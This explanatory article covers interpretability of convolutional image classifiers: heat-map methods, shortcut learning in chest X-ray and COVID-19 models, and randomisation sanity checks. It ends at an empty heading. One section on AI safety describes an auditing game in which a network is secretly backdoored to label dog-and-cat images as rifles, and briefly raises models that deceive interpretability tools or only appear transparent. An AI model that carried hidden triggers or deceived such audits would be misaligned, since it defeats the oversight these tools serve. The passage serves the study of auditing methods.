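# Visual and Mechanistic Explanations of Convolutional Image Classifiers

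## How an image classifier works and why people want to see inside it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) takes an image as a grid of numbers, slides small learned filters over it in successive layers, and outputs a score for each class. Its designers choose the number of layers and the size of the filters, but a training procedure sets the weights, the millions of numbers that determine what each filter responds to. It does this by repeatedly correcting the network on labelled photographs. The trained network may classify very well, but nobody can tell from reading the weights how it distinguishes a wok from a frying pan.

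Researchers have tried for well over a decade to make such networks transparent. Some draw heat maps over a photograph to mark the regions that contributed to the answer. Others synthesise images that strongly activate one part of the network, or trace a computation through the weights. They disagree about how much these explanations are worth, and much of the disagreement depends on details of what a CNN computes.

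### From photograph to class scores

InceptionV1 is probably the network whose internals researchers in this field have studied most thoroughly. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, and both names are still used. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three values per pixel, for a total of 150,528 numbers.

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products, then moves the filter along and does the same again. Take a 3 × 3 filter for vertical edges, and a strip of a grey image that shows a bright bar on a dark ground:

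```
image strip                      filter
10  10  90  90  90  10  10       -1   0   1
10  10  90  90  90  10  10       -1   0   1
10  10  90  90  90  10  10       -1   0   1
```

At the far left the filter covers the columns 10, 10 and 90. Its left column contributes 3 × (−1 × 10) = −30, its middle column nothing, and its right column 3 × (1 × 90) = 270, which makes 240. Moving one pixel at a time gives five results: 240, 240, 0, −240, −240. They are positive where dark turns to bright, zero inside the bar and negative where bright turns back to dark. (A real filter also adds a learned constant, here left at zero.)

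The next step, the rectified linear activation or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so the row becomes 240, 240, 0, 0, 0. These numbers are activations, the outputs of this part of the network for this image. The filter now detects edges in one direction only, and detecting edges in the opposite direction would take a second filter with the signs swapped. Without a nonlinear step such as ReLU, a stack of filters would be equivalent to one large weighted sum, so adding layers would gain nothing.

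Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small window. With windows that are three values wide and move two steps at a time, as in InceptionV1, the five numbers are reduced to two, 240 and 0. This preserves the evidence of an edge but loses some detail about its location.

Applying one filter at every position produces one channel, or unit, of a layer. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 channels. Later filters take the maps produced by earlier units as input, not pixels. A 3 × 3 filter in the second stage spans 64 maps, so it has 576 weights and can combine edges into corners or textures. Nine "Inception modules" follow, each of which applies filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks their outputs.

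| Stage | Grid of positions | Units |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Pooling, second convolution | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| Pooling, modules 3a and 3b | 28 × 28 | 256, then 480 |
| Pooling, modules 4a to 4e | 14 × 14 | 512, rising to 832 |
| Pooling, modules 5a and 5b | 7 × 7 | 832, then 1,024 |
| Average pooling | 1 × 1 | 1,024 |
| Linear layer | none | 1,000 class scores |

In later layers, the grid gets coarser and the variety of units grows. A heat map computed from the last module therefore starts out as 7 × 7 squares and must be stretched to cover the whole photograph. According to *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, units in early layers respond to edges and simple textures, those in later layers to more complex patterns, and those in the last layers to objects or parts of objects.

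Each class score is a weighted sum of the final 1,024 numbers. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With only three classes and scores of 5 for Siberian husky, 3 for Eskimo dog and 1 for frying pan, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the Eskimo dog's score then drops from 3 to 1, the husky's probability rises to 0.96, although the evidence for a husky has not changed. People who explain classifiers therefore often work with the scores instead of the probabilities.

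### Gradients

Most of the explanation methods use gradients. The gradient of a function is a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope measures how fast the output would rise if that input rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. For the edge filter, raising a pixel in the right-hand column by 1 raises the sum by 1, raising one in the left-hand column lowers it by 1, and changing one in the middle column has no effect, so the gradient is the filter's nine weights.

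ReLU, however, outputs zero where the filter gave −240, and a small change to any pixel leaves the output at zero. Every slope there is therefore zero, even though a large enough change to the pixels would make the output positive.

An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes for a whole network in one pass from the output back to the input. Training uses the slopes of the error with respect to the weights to shift each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Explanation methods hold the weights fixed and take slopes with respect to the pixels. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for vision, traces heat maps back to the idea of colouring each pixel by how sensitive the class score is to it. Such maps need no change to the network, but they tend to be noisy. They are also local, because a slope predicts how the score would react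 to a small change in the pixels, not how it would react if the dog were missing from the picture.

### What test accuracy leaves open

InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a collection of 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Their yearly competition used 1,000 of those categories, with about 1.2 million photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and each has only one label, even if it shows several kinds of object.

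The competition counted an answer as correct if the true label was among a classifier's top five guesses. InceptionV1 won in 2014 with an error of 6.67%, achieved by averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. A single network given a single crop, which is closer to what people study when they look inside a classifier, had an error of 10.07%.

Classifiers can have the same error rate but reach their answers in different ways. Suppose noodles appear in 95 of every 100 photographs of woks and almost never beside frying pans. A classifier that detects noodles and ignores the pan would score about as well as one that has learned the shape of a wok. New test photographs from the same sources would not reveal the difference, because noodles would usually appear with the woks in those too.

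Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule of this kind a shortcut if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions such as real use. They regard many of deep learning's failures as symptoms of this one problem. The organisers of the ImageNet competition had a related worry, so in 2011 they added a task in which the algorithm must also draw a box around the object, to check that it had learned the object itself and not its surroundings. This helps, but a correct box doesn't show which features the algorithm used to classify the image, or whether they were inside the box.

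### Three questions about a classifier

People who ask what a classifier relies on may want quite different things.

Heat maps show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier's answer. Grad-CAM, a popular method, produces them by using gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer. Heat maps show where the important regions are, but not which properties of those regions mattered. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a highlighted patch on a bird does not reveal whether the network has detected a beak or merely a bright area. One quantitative approach is to delete the supposedly important pixels step by step and record how fast the class score falls. Another is to count how often the hottest pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but this can penalize an accurate heat map. If a classifier relies on noodles to recognize a wok, an accurate heat map would highlight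 the noodles and miss the box around the wok.

Other people want to know what a unit responds to in general, rather than in a particular image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) treats this as a separate line of research from heat maps. One method is to collect dataset examples, the real photographs that activate the unit most strongly. These can mislead because things occur together in photographs. If every example shows a dog with a tennis ball, the viewer cannot tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both. Feature visualisation is meant to avoid this problem by synthesising an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, so that in principle the image contains only what drives the unit. A quantitative method uses photographs in which people have outlined dogs, balls and other things by hand, and measures how far the area where the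 unit is active overlaps with the area of each labelled thing.

Knowing that a unit responds to cars does not explain how the network's weights produce that response. Work on circuits tries to explain this. In *Zoom In*, Goh, Petrov, Carter and colleagues (2020) argue that studying the connections between neurons can reveal "meaningful algorithms in the weights of neural networks". Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a car detector that combines input from wheel detectors active in the lower part of the car with other visual signals. An ablation would measure how far the car detector's activation drops when the wheel detectors are switched off.

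### The case for looking

All these measurements are limited because someone has to decide beforehand what to measure. Nobody thinks to test a classifier on woks without noodles until they suspect it relies on the noodles to recognize a wok. Advocates of visual methods argue that people take in a picture quickly and notice what is odd about it, including faults they weren't looking for.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) presents a map of InceptionV1 in which each grid cell represents an average of similar activations and is labelled with the class it most supports. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a version that contrasts woks with frying pans. Much of the contrast was as expected, with frying pans more squarish and woks rounder and deeper. But the model also treated noodles as evidence for a wok, and adding noodles to the corner of an image was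 enough to fool it. The link between noodles and woks seems to me obvious only in hindsight, so a tool was useful for finding it.

 

The case is convincing because a doctored photograph was used to test the suspicion raised by the picture. Measuring how often the classifier relies on noodles would take a count over many photographs.

According to *Learned Features*, InceptionV1 has over 5,000 channels. Seeing what excites each one, what suppresses it and a handful of photographs for both means looking at more than 50,000 images. Many of those images match no concept that people have a word for. The chapter also warns of an illusion of interpretability. A viewer who has seen that one neuron responds to daisies may think they understand the network, even though its channels interact in complex ways and several may respond to the same thing.

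### The safety argument

Some researchers study image classifiers as practice for understanding systems with far more at stake. Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes how Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability team, expected this work to make advanced AI safer. Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate and credited many of the ideas to a wider circle of colleagues. The post lists four benefits in Olah's order of importance.

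1. **Audits before deployment.** Developers inspect a trained model with every tool they have, and if it has learned the wrong thing they discard it and try again. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it classifies images with both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another has to find the change without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger adds a condition: the model must not be actively deceiving the tools.
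2. **Deliberate design.** Developers who understand why a model works can build the next one on purpose, where they now try many variations and keep what scores best. They should also get a better idea of how it will fail.
3. **Feedback on process.** Training could reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer, much as teachers ask pupils to show their work. The risk is a model that only appears transparent.
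4. **Microscopes in place of agents.** People could train a model on data, study what it has learned and act on that knowledge themselves, without letting the model act in the world. Olah thought such systems unlikely to be competitive and put most of his hope in the other three.

Olah accepted that better understanding would probably also speed up the development of more powerful AI, but bet that the benefits would outweigh this. The larger dispute is over whether the understanding is attainable. Olah was optimistic because stronger vision models seemed to have clearer concepts, with InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected that trend to last until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would become increasingly alien. Daniel Filan, in a later review under Hubinger's post, found this evidence weak. He argued that a network may use simple concepts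 that are still hard to recover from its weights, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover human concepts from the wiring of a brain. He granted that Olah's team had since explained some of the internals of a vision model, but they had inspected weights and neurons by hand, and he did not expect that to scale.

The law sometimes requires explanations too. Amodei cites mortgage assessments, where decisions are legally required to be explainable, so opaque models cannot be used. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems.

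### CNNs beside vision transformers

CNNs are no longer the only models used for image recognition. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention, without a stack of sliding filters. Nguyen and colleagues note that heat-map methods designed around convolutional layers do not suit vision transformers, and that researchers turned instead to the attention values, which can mislead when used alone. Both designs are now used in medical imaging and other fields.

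CNNs still have practical advantages as a test bed. The InceptionV1 layers that Szegedy and colleagues list add up to about 6.8 million weights, while Amodei speaks of billions of numbers in modern generative systems. The inputs are pictures, so people can check a claim about a unit against something they can see. Researchers can also test new methods against a long record of published findings. Some of the ideas have carried over to language models. Amodei recounts that he and Olah took the search for interpretable neurons from vision to language models when they founded Anthropic, and found that most neurons there mixed many unrelated concepts, a problem researchers had already met on a smaller scale in InceptionV1.

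## Heat maps used to check chest X-ray classifiers

Researchers have used heat maps to check whether chest X-ray classifiers rely on the lungs or on something else. A classifier that detects a hospital's X-ray equipment instead of pneumonia could harm patients, and chest radiographs contain many cues to the equipment used, including the metal letters that mark the patient's left or right side and the way a scanner's images are processed. Heat maps have helped to expose faulty classifiers, but most of the proof came from other tests.

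### How Grad-CAM computes a map

Many popular heat maps descend from class activation mapping (CAM), which *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) dates to 2016. CAM works for networks that, like InceptionV1, end with average pooling and a single linear layer. The score for a class is a weighted sum of channel averages, plus a learned constant. Weighting the channels before averaging gives the same result, so CAM multiplies each channel's grid by its weight for the class and adds up the grids. The average of the resulting map is the class score without the constant, and the positions with the highest values contributed most to the score.

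Other networks have more layers between the last convolution and the class scores, so no single weight connects a channel to a class. Grad-CAM estimates one from gradients:

```
weight of channel k:  a_k = average of dy/dA_k over all positions
heat map:             H   = ReLU(a_1 × A_1 + a_2 × A_2 + ...)
```

Here *y* is the class score, A_k is the grid of activations in channel k, and dy/dA_k is the matching grid of slopes, one for each activation. Suppose the last convolutional layer of a pneumonia classifier had only two channels, each on a 2 × 2 grid:

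```
channel 1    slopes for 1    channel 2    slopes for 2
4  0         0.6  0.8        0  3         -0.4  -0.2
2  0         0.2  0.4        1  0         -0.2   0.0
```

The slopes average 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.2 for channel 2. The top left of the map is therefore 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2, the top right is 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6, the bottom left is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, and the bottom right is 0. ReLU turns the −0.6 into zero:

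```
2.0  0
0.8  0
```

The heat map would show a bright patch at the top left and a fainter one below it. It would not show that channel 2 counted against pneumonia at the top right. Averaging the slopes also hides that the score was most sensitive to channel 1 at the top right. The slope there was 0.8, but the method uses 0.5 everywhere.

The map is as coarse as the grid, which is 7 × 7 in the last convolutional layer of both InceptionV1 and DenseNet-121, a CNN that several of the groups below used. Each square covers 32 × 32 pixels of the radiograph, although smoothly enlarging the map makes it look more precise than it is. A small nodule and a metal letter beside it could fall into the same square. Some successors of Grad-CAM use earlier layers with finer grids, but Eshghi and colleagues caution that higher resolution can amplify noise.

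### Pneumonia classifiers and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether pneumonia classifiers still worked on radiographs from hospitals outside their training data. They had 112,120 radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai radiographs had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

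The classifiers were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random radiograph with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

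The classifier had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Recognising the hospital helps a great deal in the pooled test, because more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in that test came from Mount Sinai, though it doesn't help to rank patients within one hospital. Ranking radiographs by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

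A separate CNN, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH radiographs and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The heat maps in the study explain this network, not the pneumonia classifiers.

The team made these maps in two ways. They first used CAM to calculate how strongly each of the 49 squares alone indicated that a radiograph came from NIH. Across 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 squares per radiograph each identified the hospital with at least 95% probability, and no radiograph had fewer than 21 such squares. For individual radiographs, they then subtracted the scores for the other hospitals and the mean of the map to highlight only the most influential regions. Those maps have a bright spot on the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right.

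Covering the token would not solve the problem, since the first kind of map shows that most of the image carried information about the hospital. Someone who saw only the second kind might think the token was the sole cause. Both kinds came from the same network, but the team scaled the colours in the second so that the token stood out. This was reasonable, because a map with nearly every square highlighted would not have shown the token at all.

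The best evidence that the pneumonia classifiers used the hospital as a cue comes from an experiment without heat maps; the findings above do not prove it. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the classifier's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The classifier thus scored higher on the pooled test and lower in Indiana when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. The Indiana figures are less certain, since only 39 of those radiographs showed pneumonia, but the rise on the pooled test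 is hard to explain unless the classifier used the hospital as a cue.

Another CNN identified, without error, whether each of 6,254 portable radiographs came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images in inverted colours, with air in white. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the radiographs. Inverted colours affect the whole image, so a heat map has no particular area to mark.

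### COVID-19 classifiers and their training data

In 2020 several groups reported CNNs that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to doubt these results before they drew any heat maps, because many of the groups had taken all their positive examples from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources would separate the classes perfectly. Janizek explains in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a network trained on such data can learn to recognise the data set without learning anything about the disease.

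DeGrave and colleagues trained classifiers in the same way, using 408 positive radiographs from a public collection of published figures and other online images, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They also built a second data set in which both classes came from one region of Spain. They reported internal AUCs above 0.99 for both data sets. When they tested the classifiers trained on each data set with radiographs from the other, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. The classifiers had lost about half of their advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5), or somewhat more.

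The team considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, which some researchers expect to be less prone to shortcuts, showed the same drop. The positive radiographs from publications might also have shown clearer signs of disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the team counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

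DeGrave and colleagues used a heat-map method called Expected Gradients to find out which cues the classifiers used. For each pixel, the method takes the difference in brightness between the radiograph and a comparison image, here one without COVID-19. It multiplies this difference by the gradient of the classifier's output at a blend of the two images, then averages the result over many comparison images and blends. Unlike Grad-CAM, it gives every pixel its own value, so it can pick out a single letter on the radiograph.

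The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the sources, and arrows that appeared only in the positive images from publications. Other maps highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart or the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19. In one positive radiograph, the diaphragm was the only highlighted region.

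The team then trained generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive and the reverse. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. These changes show how the two classes differ in the data, but a particular classifier may not use those differences. To check, the researchers ran the altered radiographs through their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class.

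The most direct test was to swap the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. In the pair shown, the marker from the positive image raised the negative image's output from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, or from a probability of about one in a million to just under 50%. The opposite swap lowered the positive image's output from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of about 99%, so the marker can't have been the only cue. The control was to swap 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Going by the reported p-values, none of these lowered the positive image's output by more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's output by more.

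The heat maps highlighted the shoulders in positive radiographs but not in negative ones. In a test of this cue, moving the shoulders of a negative radiograph to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log odds of a positive classification by about 6.5. Because these results are for individual radiographs, they show that shoulder position could change the classifier's output by a large amount, but not how often it changed a diagnosis.

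I think this is where heat maps were most useful in medical imaging. The researchers already suspected the data, but only in general terms, so they used the maps to find candidate patches of the radiograph and then tested those patches by swapping them.

DeGrave and colleagues found that CNNs could predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, on data from new hospitals as well as the original ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a classifier can use it as a shortcut and still pass an external test. They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained in external tests depended on such shortcuts.

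Janizek also told the Allen School that a classifier may seem to behave well when someone looks at only a few radiographs, and that the problems become clear only after looking at many. This is a practical weakness of heat maps, because a person has to examine each one.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' annotations

Wishful thinking can bias people who judge a heat map by eye. A more quantitative approach is to ask radiologists to mark the abnormality and then measure how well the map matches their annotation. One common score, intersection over union, divides the area the map and the annotation share by the total area they cover together.

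The coarseness of Grad-CAM lowers this score for small findings. A nodule of 16 × 16 pixels can lie inside one square of the 7 × 7 grid, which covers 32 × 32 pixels. Even a map that highlighted only that square would score 256/1,024, or 0.25. The coarseness would lower the score much less for an enlarged heart that fills a dozen squares.

Resolution aside, a low score may mean that the map missed a nodule the classifier used. Or, as with the noodles and the wok, the map may be accurate and the classifier may have used something outside the annotation, such as the metal letter in the corner. Both are problems for a doctor, but an inaccurate map requires a better explanation method, while a classifier that uses a shortcut needs to be improved itself.

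When a heat map highlights a letter on the X-ray instead of the annotated region, either the classifier relies on the letter or the map is wrong. Replacing the letter with a neutral one tests this without relying on the annotation. If the class score changes a lot, the map was right about the letter and the classifier is at fault. If the score barely changes, the map is suspect. Methods that delete highlighted pixels step by step apply the same idea to whole maps.

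The annotations can be flawed too. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, point out that radiologists often draw large boxes in which the disease occupies only a small part. A map that marked only the diseased tissue would cover little of the box. Faruqui and Dubey therefore measure both how much of the annotation the map covers and how precisely the map stays within it. They also note that many heat-map methods performed inconsistently in recent large quantitative benchmarks.

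A high score doesn't prove that a classifier is sound either. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. Many of the positive radiographs in the NIH data show patients who already have the tube, so a CNN may learn to detect it instead of the collapsed lung. Because the tube can lie close to the collapsed lung, a coarse map could still overlap well with a radiologist's outline. The shortcut might also work at other hospitals, since they use tubes too. It would fail for patients who have just arrived in an emergency department and have no tube yet, and they need the diagnosis most.

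Faruqui and Dubey trained the classifier to produce better maps by adding a penalty to the usual classification error, based on how a Grad-CAM map compares with the radiologists' boxes. They trained 224 versions of DenseNet-121 on VinDr-CXR, a public data set of over 18,000 annotated radiographs, to compare eight training objectives at four penalty strengths for seven findings. They report that the maps agreed better with the boxes while accuracy stayed comparable. Gradients of the raw scores gave more stable maps than gradients of the probabilities, and changing the penalty's strength traded coverage of the box against precision.

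They describe the improvement as greater "spatial faithfulness", but a map can agree with a radiologist without being faithful to what the network computes. Training the network to produce plausible maps also makes those maps weaker evidence that the classifier is right. Units in the last convolutional layer take in pixels from well outside their own square, so information from a marker could still reach a position inside the box. Swapping the markers, or testing on data where they no longer predict the disease, would show whether the classifier still relied on them.

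### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew that their data were suspect, but a hospital engineer who receives a finished classifier may not know whether its training data were. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would alert such a person in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used photographs of dogs, radiographs of knees, and radiographs of hands, from which a CNN estimates the patient's stage of bone development.

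The researchers added an artificial cue (a hospital tag with the letters MGH, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. For normal classifiers, this rate had to stay below 10% for every cue. The researchers therefore knew which classifiers relied on a shortcut, a ground truth that Zech and DeGrave lacked.

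The researchers compared four heat-map methods, not including Grad-CAM: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients resembles Expected Gradients with a single comparison image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass. The scores below measure the visual similarity of two maps for the hand radiographs with the hospital tag. Identical maps score 1, and the researchers considered 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high.

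| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut classifier on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut and normal classifiers on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal classifier on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps correctly highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the classifier relied on it (first row). The most damaging result is that they highlighted it almost as strongly for classifiers that didn't use it (last row). Guided Backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also the most prone to this false alarm. A highlighted marker is therefore a reason to run a swap test, since the heat map alone doesn't show that the classifier uses the marker.

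The middle row covers an engineer who only has images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in this situation. Their figures clearly support this for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely differed between the normal classifier and the one with the shortcut. For the other three methods, the maps from the two classifiers were only weakly similar. But an engineer with one classifier has no normal version to compare it with, and the images contain no tag for a map to highlight.

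All four methods performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the cue was present. This matters for medicine, where differences in image processing may have no clear outline.

The team also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, people who saw only the predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. So the maps may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the user names, rejected it, with a median of 2.

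Heat maps may still help users who already suspect a particular cue, but they don't always. Adebayo and colleagues largely agree that they help, at least for visible cues, and advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue and for the class it is thought to predict. The COVID-19 work is consistent with this, since most of the relevant cues were visible in the radiographs under inspection and the researchers had reason to look for them. However, the warned participants with SmoothGrad maps had both advantages and did not reject the faulty classifier. Unlike those participants, DeGrave and colleagues also had the swap test.

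*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) questions the negative conclusion about unknown shortcuts. It argues that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting them, as its subtitle puts it, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

Researchers can also search for shortcuts without heat maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each test a data set for one kind of cue. If such a "detective" can separate the COVID-19 cases from the rest, the data contain that shortcut. Both sharpness and contrast distinguished the classes in COVIDx, an early open data set from computer scientists, but not in three data sets that medical professionals had curated. The detectives can therefore detect cues much like the blur that the heat maps failed to reveal, but someone must think of a cue before they can build a detective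 for it.

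## Heat maps tested by randomising the network

A heat map can look convincing even if it depends very little on the classifier it is supposed to explain. In the experiments on hand radiographs, Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same maps for a normal classifier as for one with a planted shortcut. One can check a method for this fault by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and seeing whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on several popular methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and some failed.

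### Three ways to turn gradients into a map

The plain gradient map gives each pixel the slope of the class score with respect to that pixel. With S for the score and x_i for pixel i:

```
gradient map:  E_i = dS/dx_i
```

At a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation passes a slope back if the ReLU's output was positive, and otherwise passes back zero. Guided Backpropagation adds the condition that the slope must itself be positive:

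```
plain:   R_below = R_above  if f > 0,                  otherwise 0
guided:  R_below = R_above  if f > 0 and R_above > 0,  otherwise 0
```

Here f is the output of the ReLU and R is the slope on either side of it. If three ReLUs have outputs of 2, 3 and 0 and receive slopes of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.9, the plain method passes back 0.6, −0.4 and 0, while the guided method passes back 0.6, 0 and 0. The guided maps look cleaner, but their values are no longer the slopes of the class score.

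Slopes can also miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient map gives x no credit, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output to 0. Guided Backpropagation has the same problem.

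Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline image b, usually a black one, to the actual image x:

```
IG_i = (x_i - b_i) × ∫ dS/dx_i at the point b + t(x - b),  for t from 0 to 1
```

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, which equals the change in the output. In larger networks too, the credits of all the pixels add up to the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline, a property called completeness.

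Completeness makes the credits depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, x_i − b_i is zero for every black pixel, so a black area of a radiograph gets no credit even if the classifier relies on it. There may also be several defensible ways to divide the credit. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while another method that also satisfies completeness gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

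"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses mathematical requirements because it found no satisfactory experimental test. When a map looked wrong, there was no way to tell whether the method or the classifier was at fault. Randomising the network removes part of this difficulty, because the tester knows that the network no longer contains anything learned for the map to explain.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

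Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They randomised the weights of the layer nearest the output, then those of the layer below it as well, and so on until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. After each step they computed a new map for the same image and compared it with the original map. They also tried randomising one layer at a time and leaving the rest intact.

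Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise which label went with which image. They gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same maps for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, those maps cannot reflect the relationship between images and labels.

The team compared maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one using the signs of the credits and one ignoring them, which measure how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. The other two were the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and a correlation between summaries of the edges in each map. Including the signs can greatly change the rank correlation. For example, if four pixels have credits of 5, −4, 1 and 0 before randomisation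 and −5, 4, 1 and 0 afterwards, the rank correlation is 1 without the signs and −0.8 with them.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the team randomised the weights or the labels. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the team randomised, and they still highlighted plausible parts of the digits after the network was trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed the weight test. Measured by SSIM, however, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

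Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of Inception v3, and the rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The same happened with a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Someone looking at the maps could therefore easily mistake a randomised network's map for a working network's.

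### Why an untrained network can outline an object

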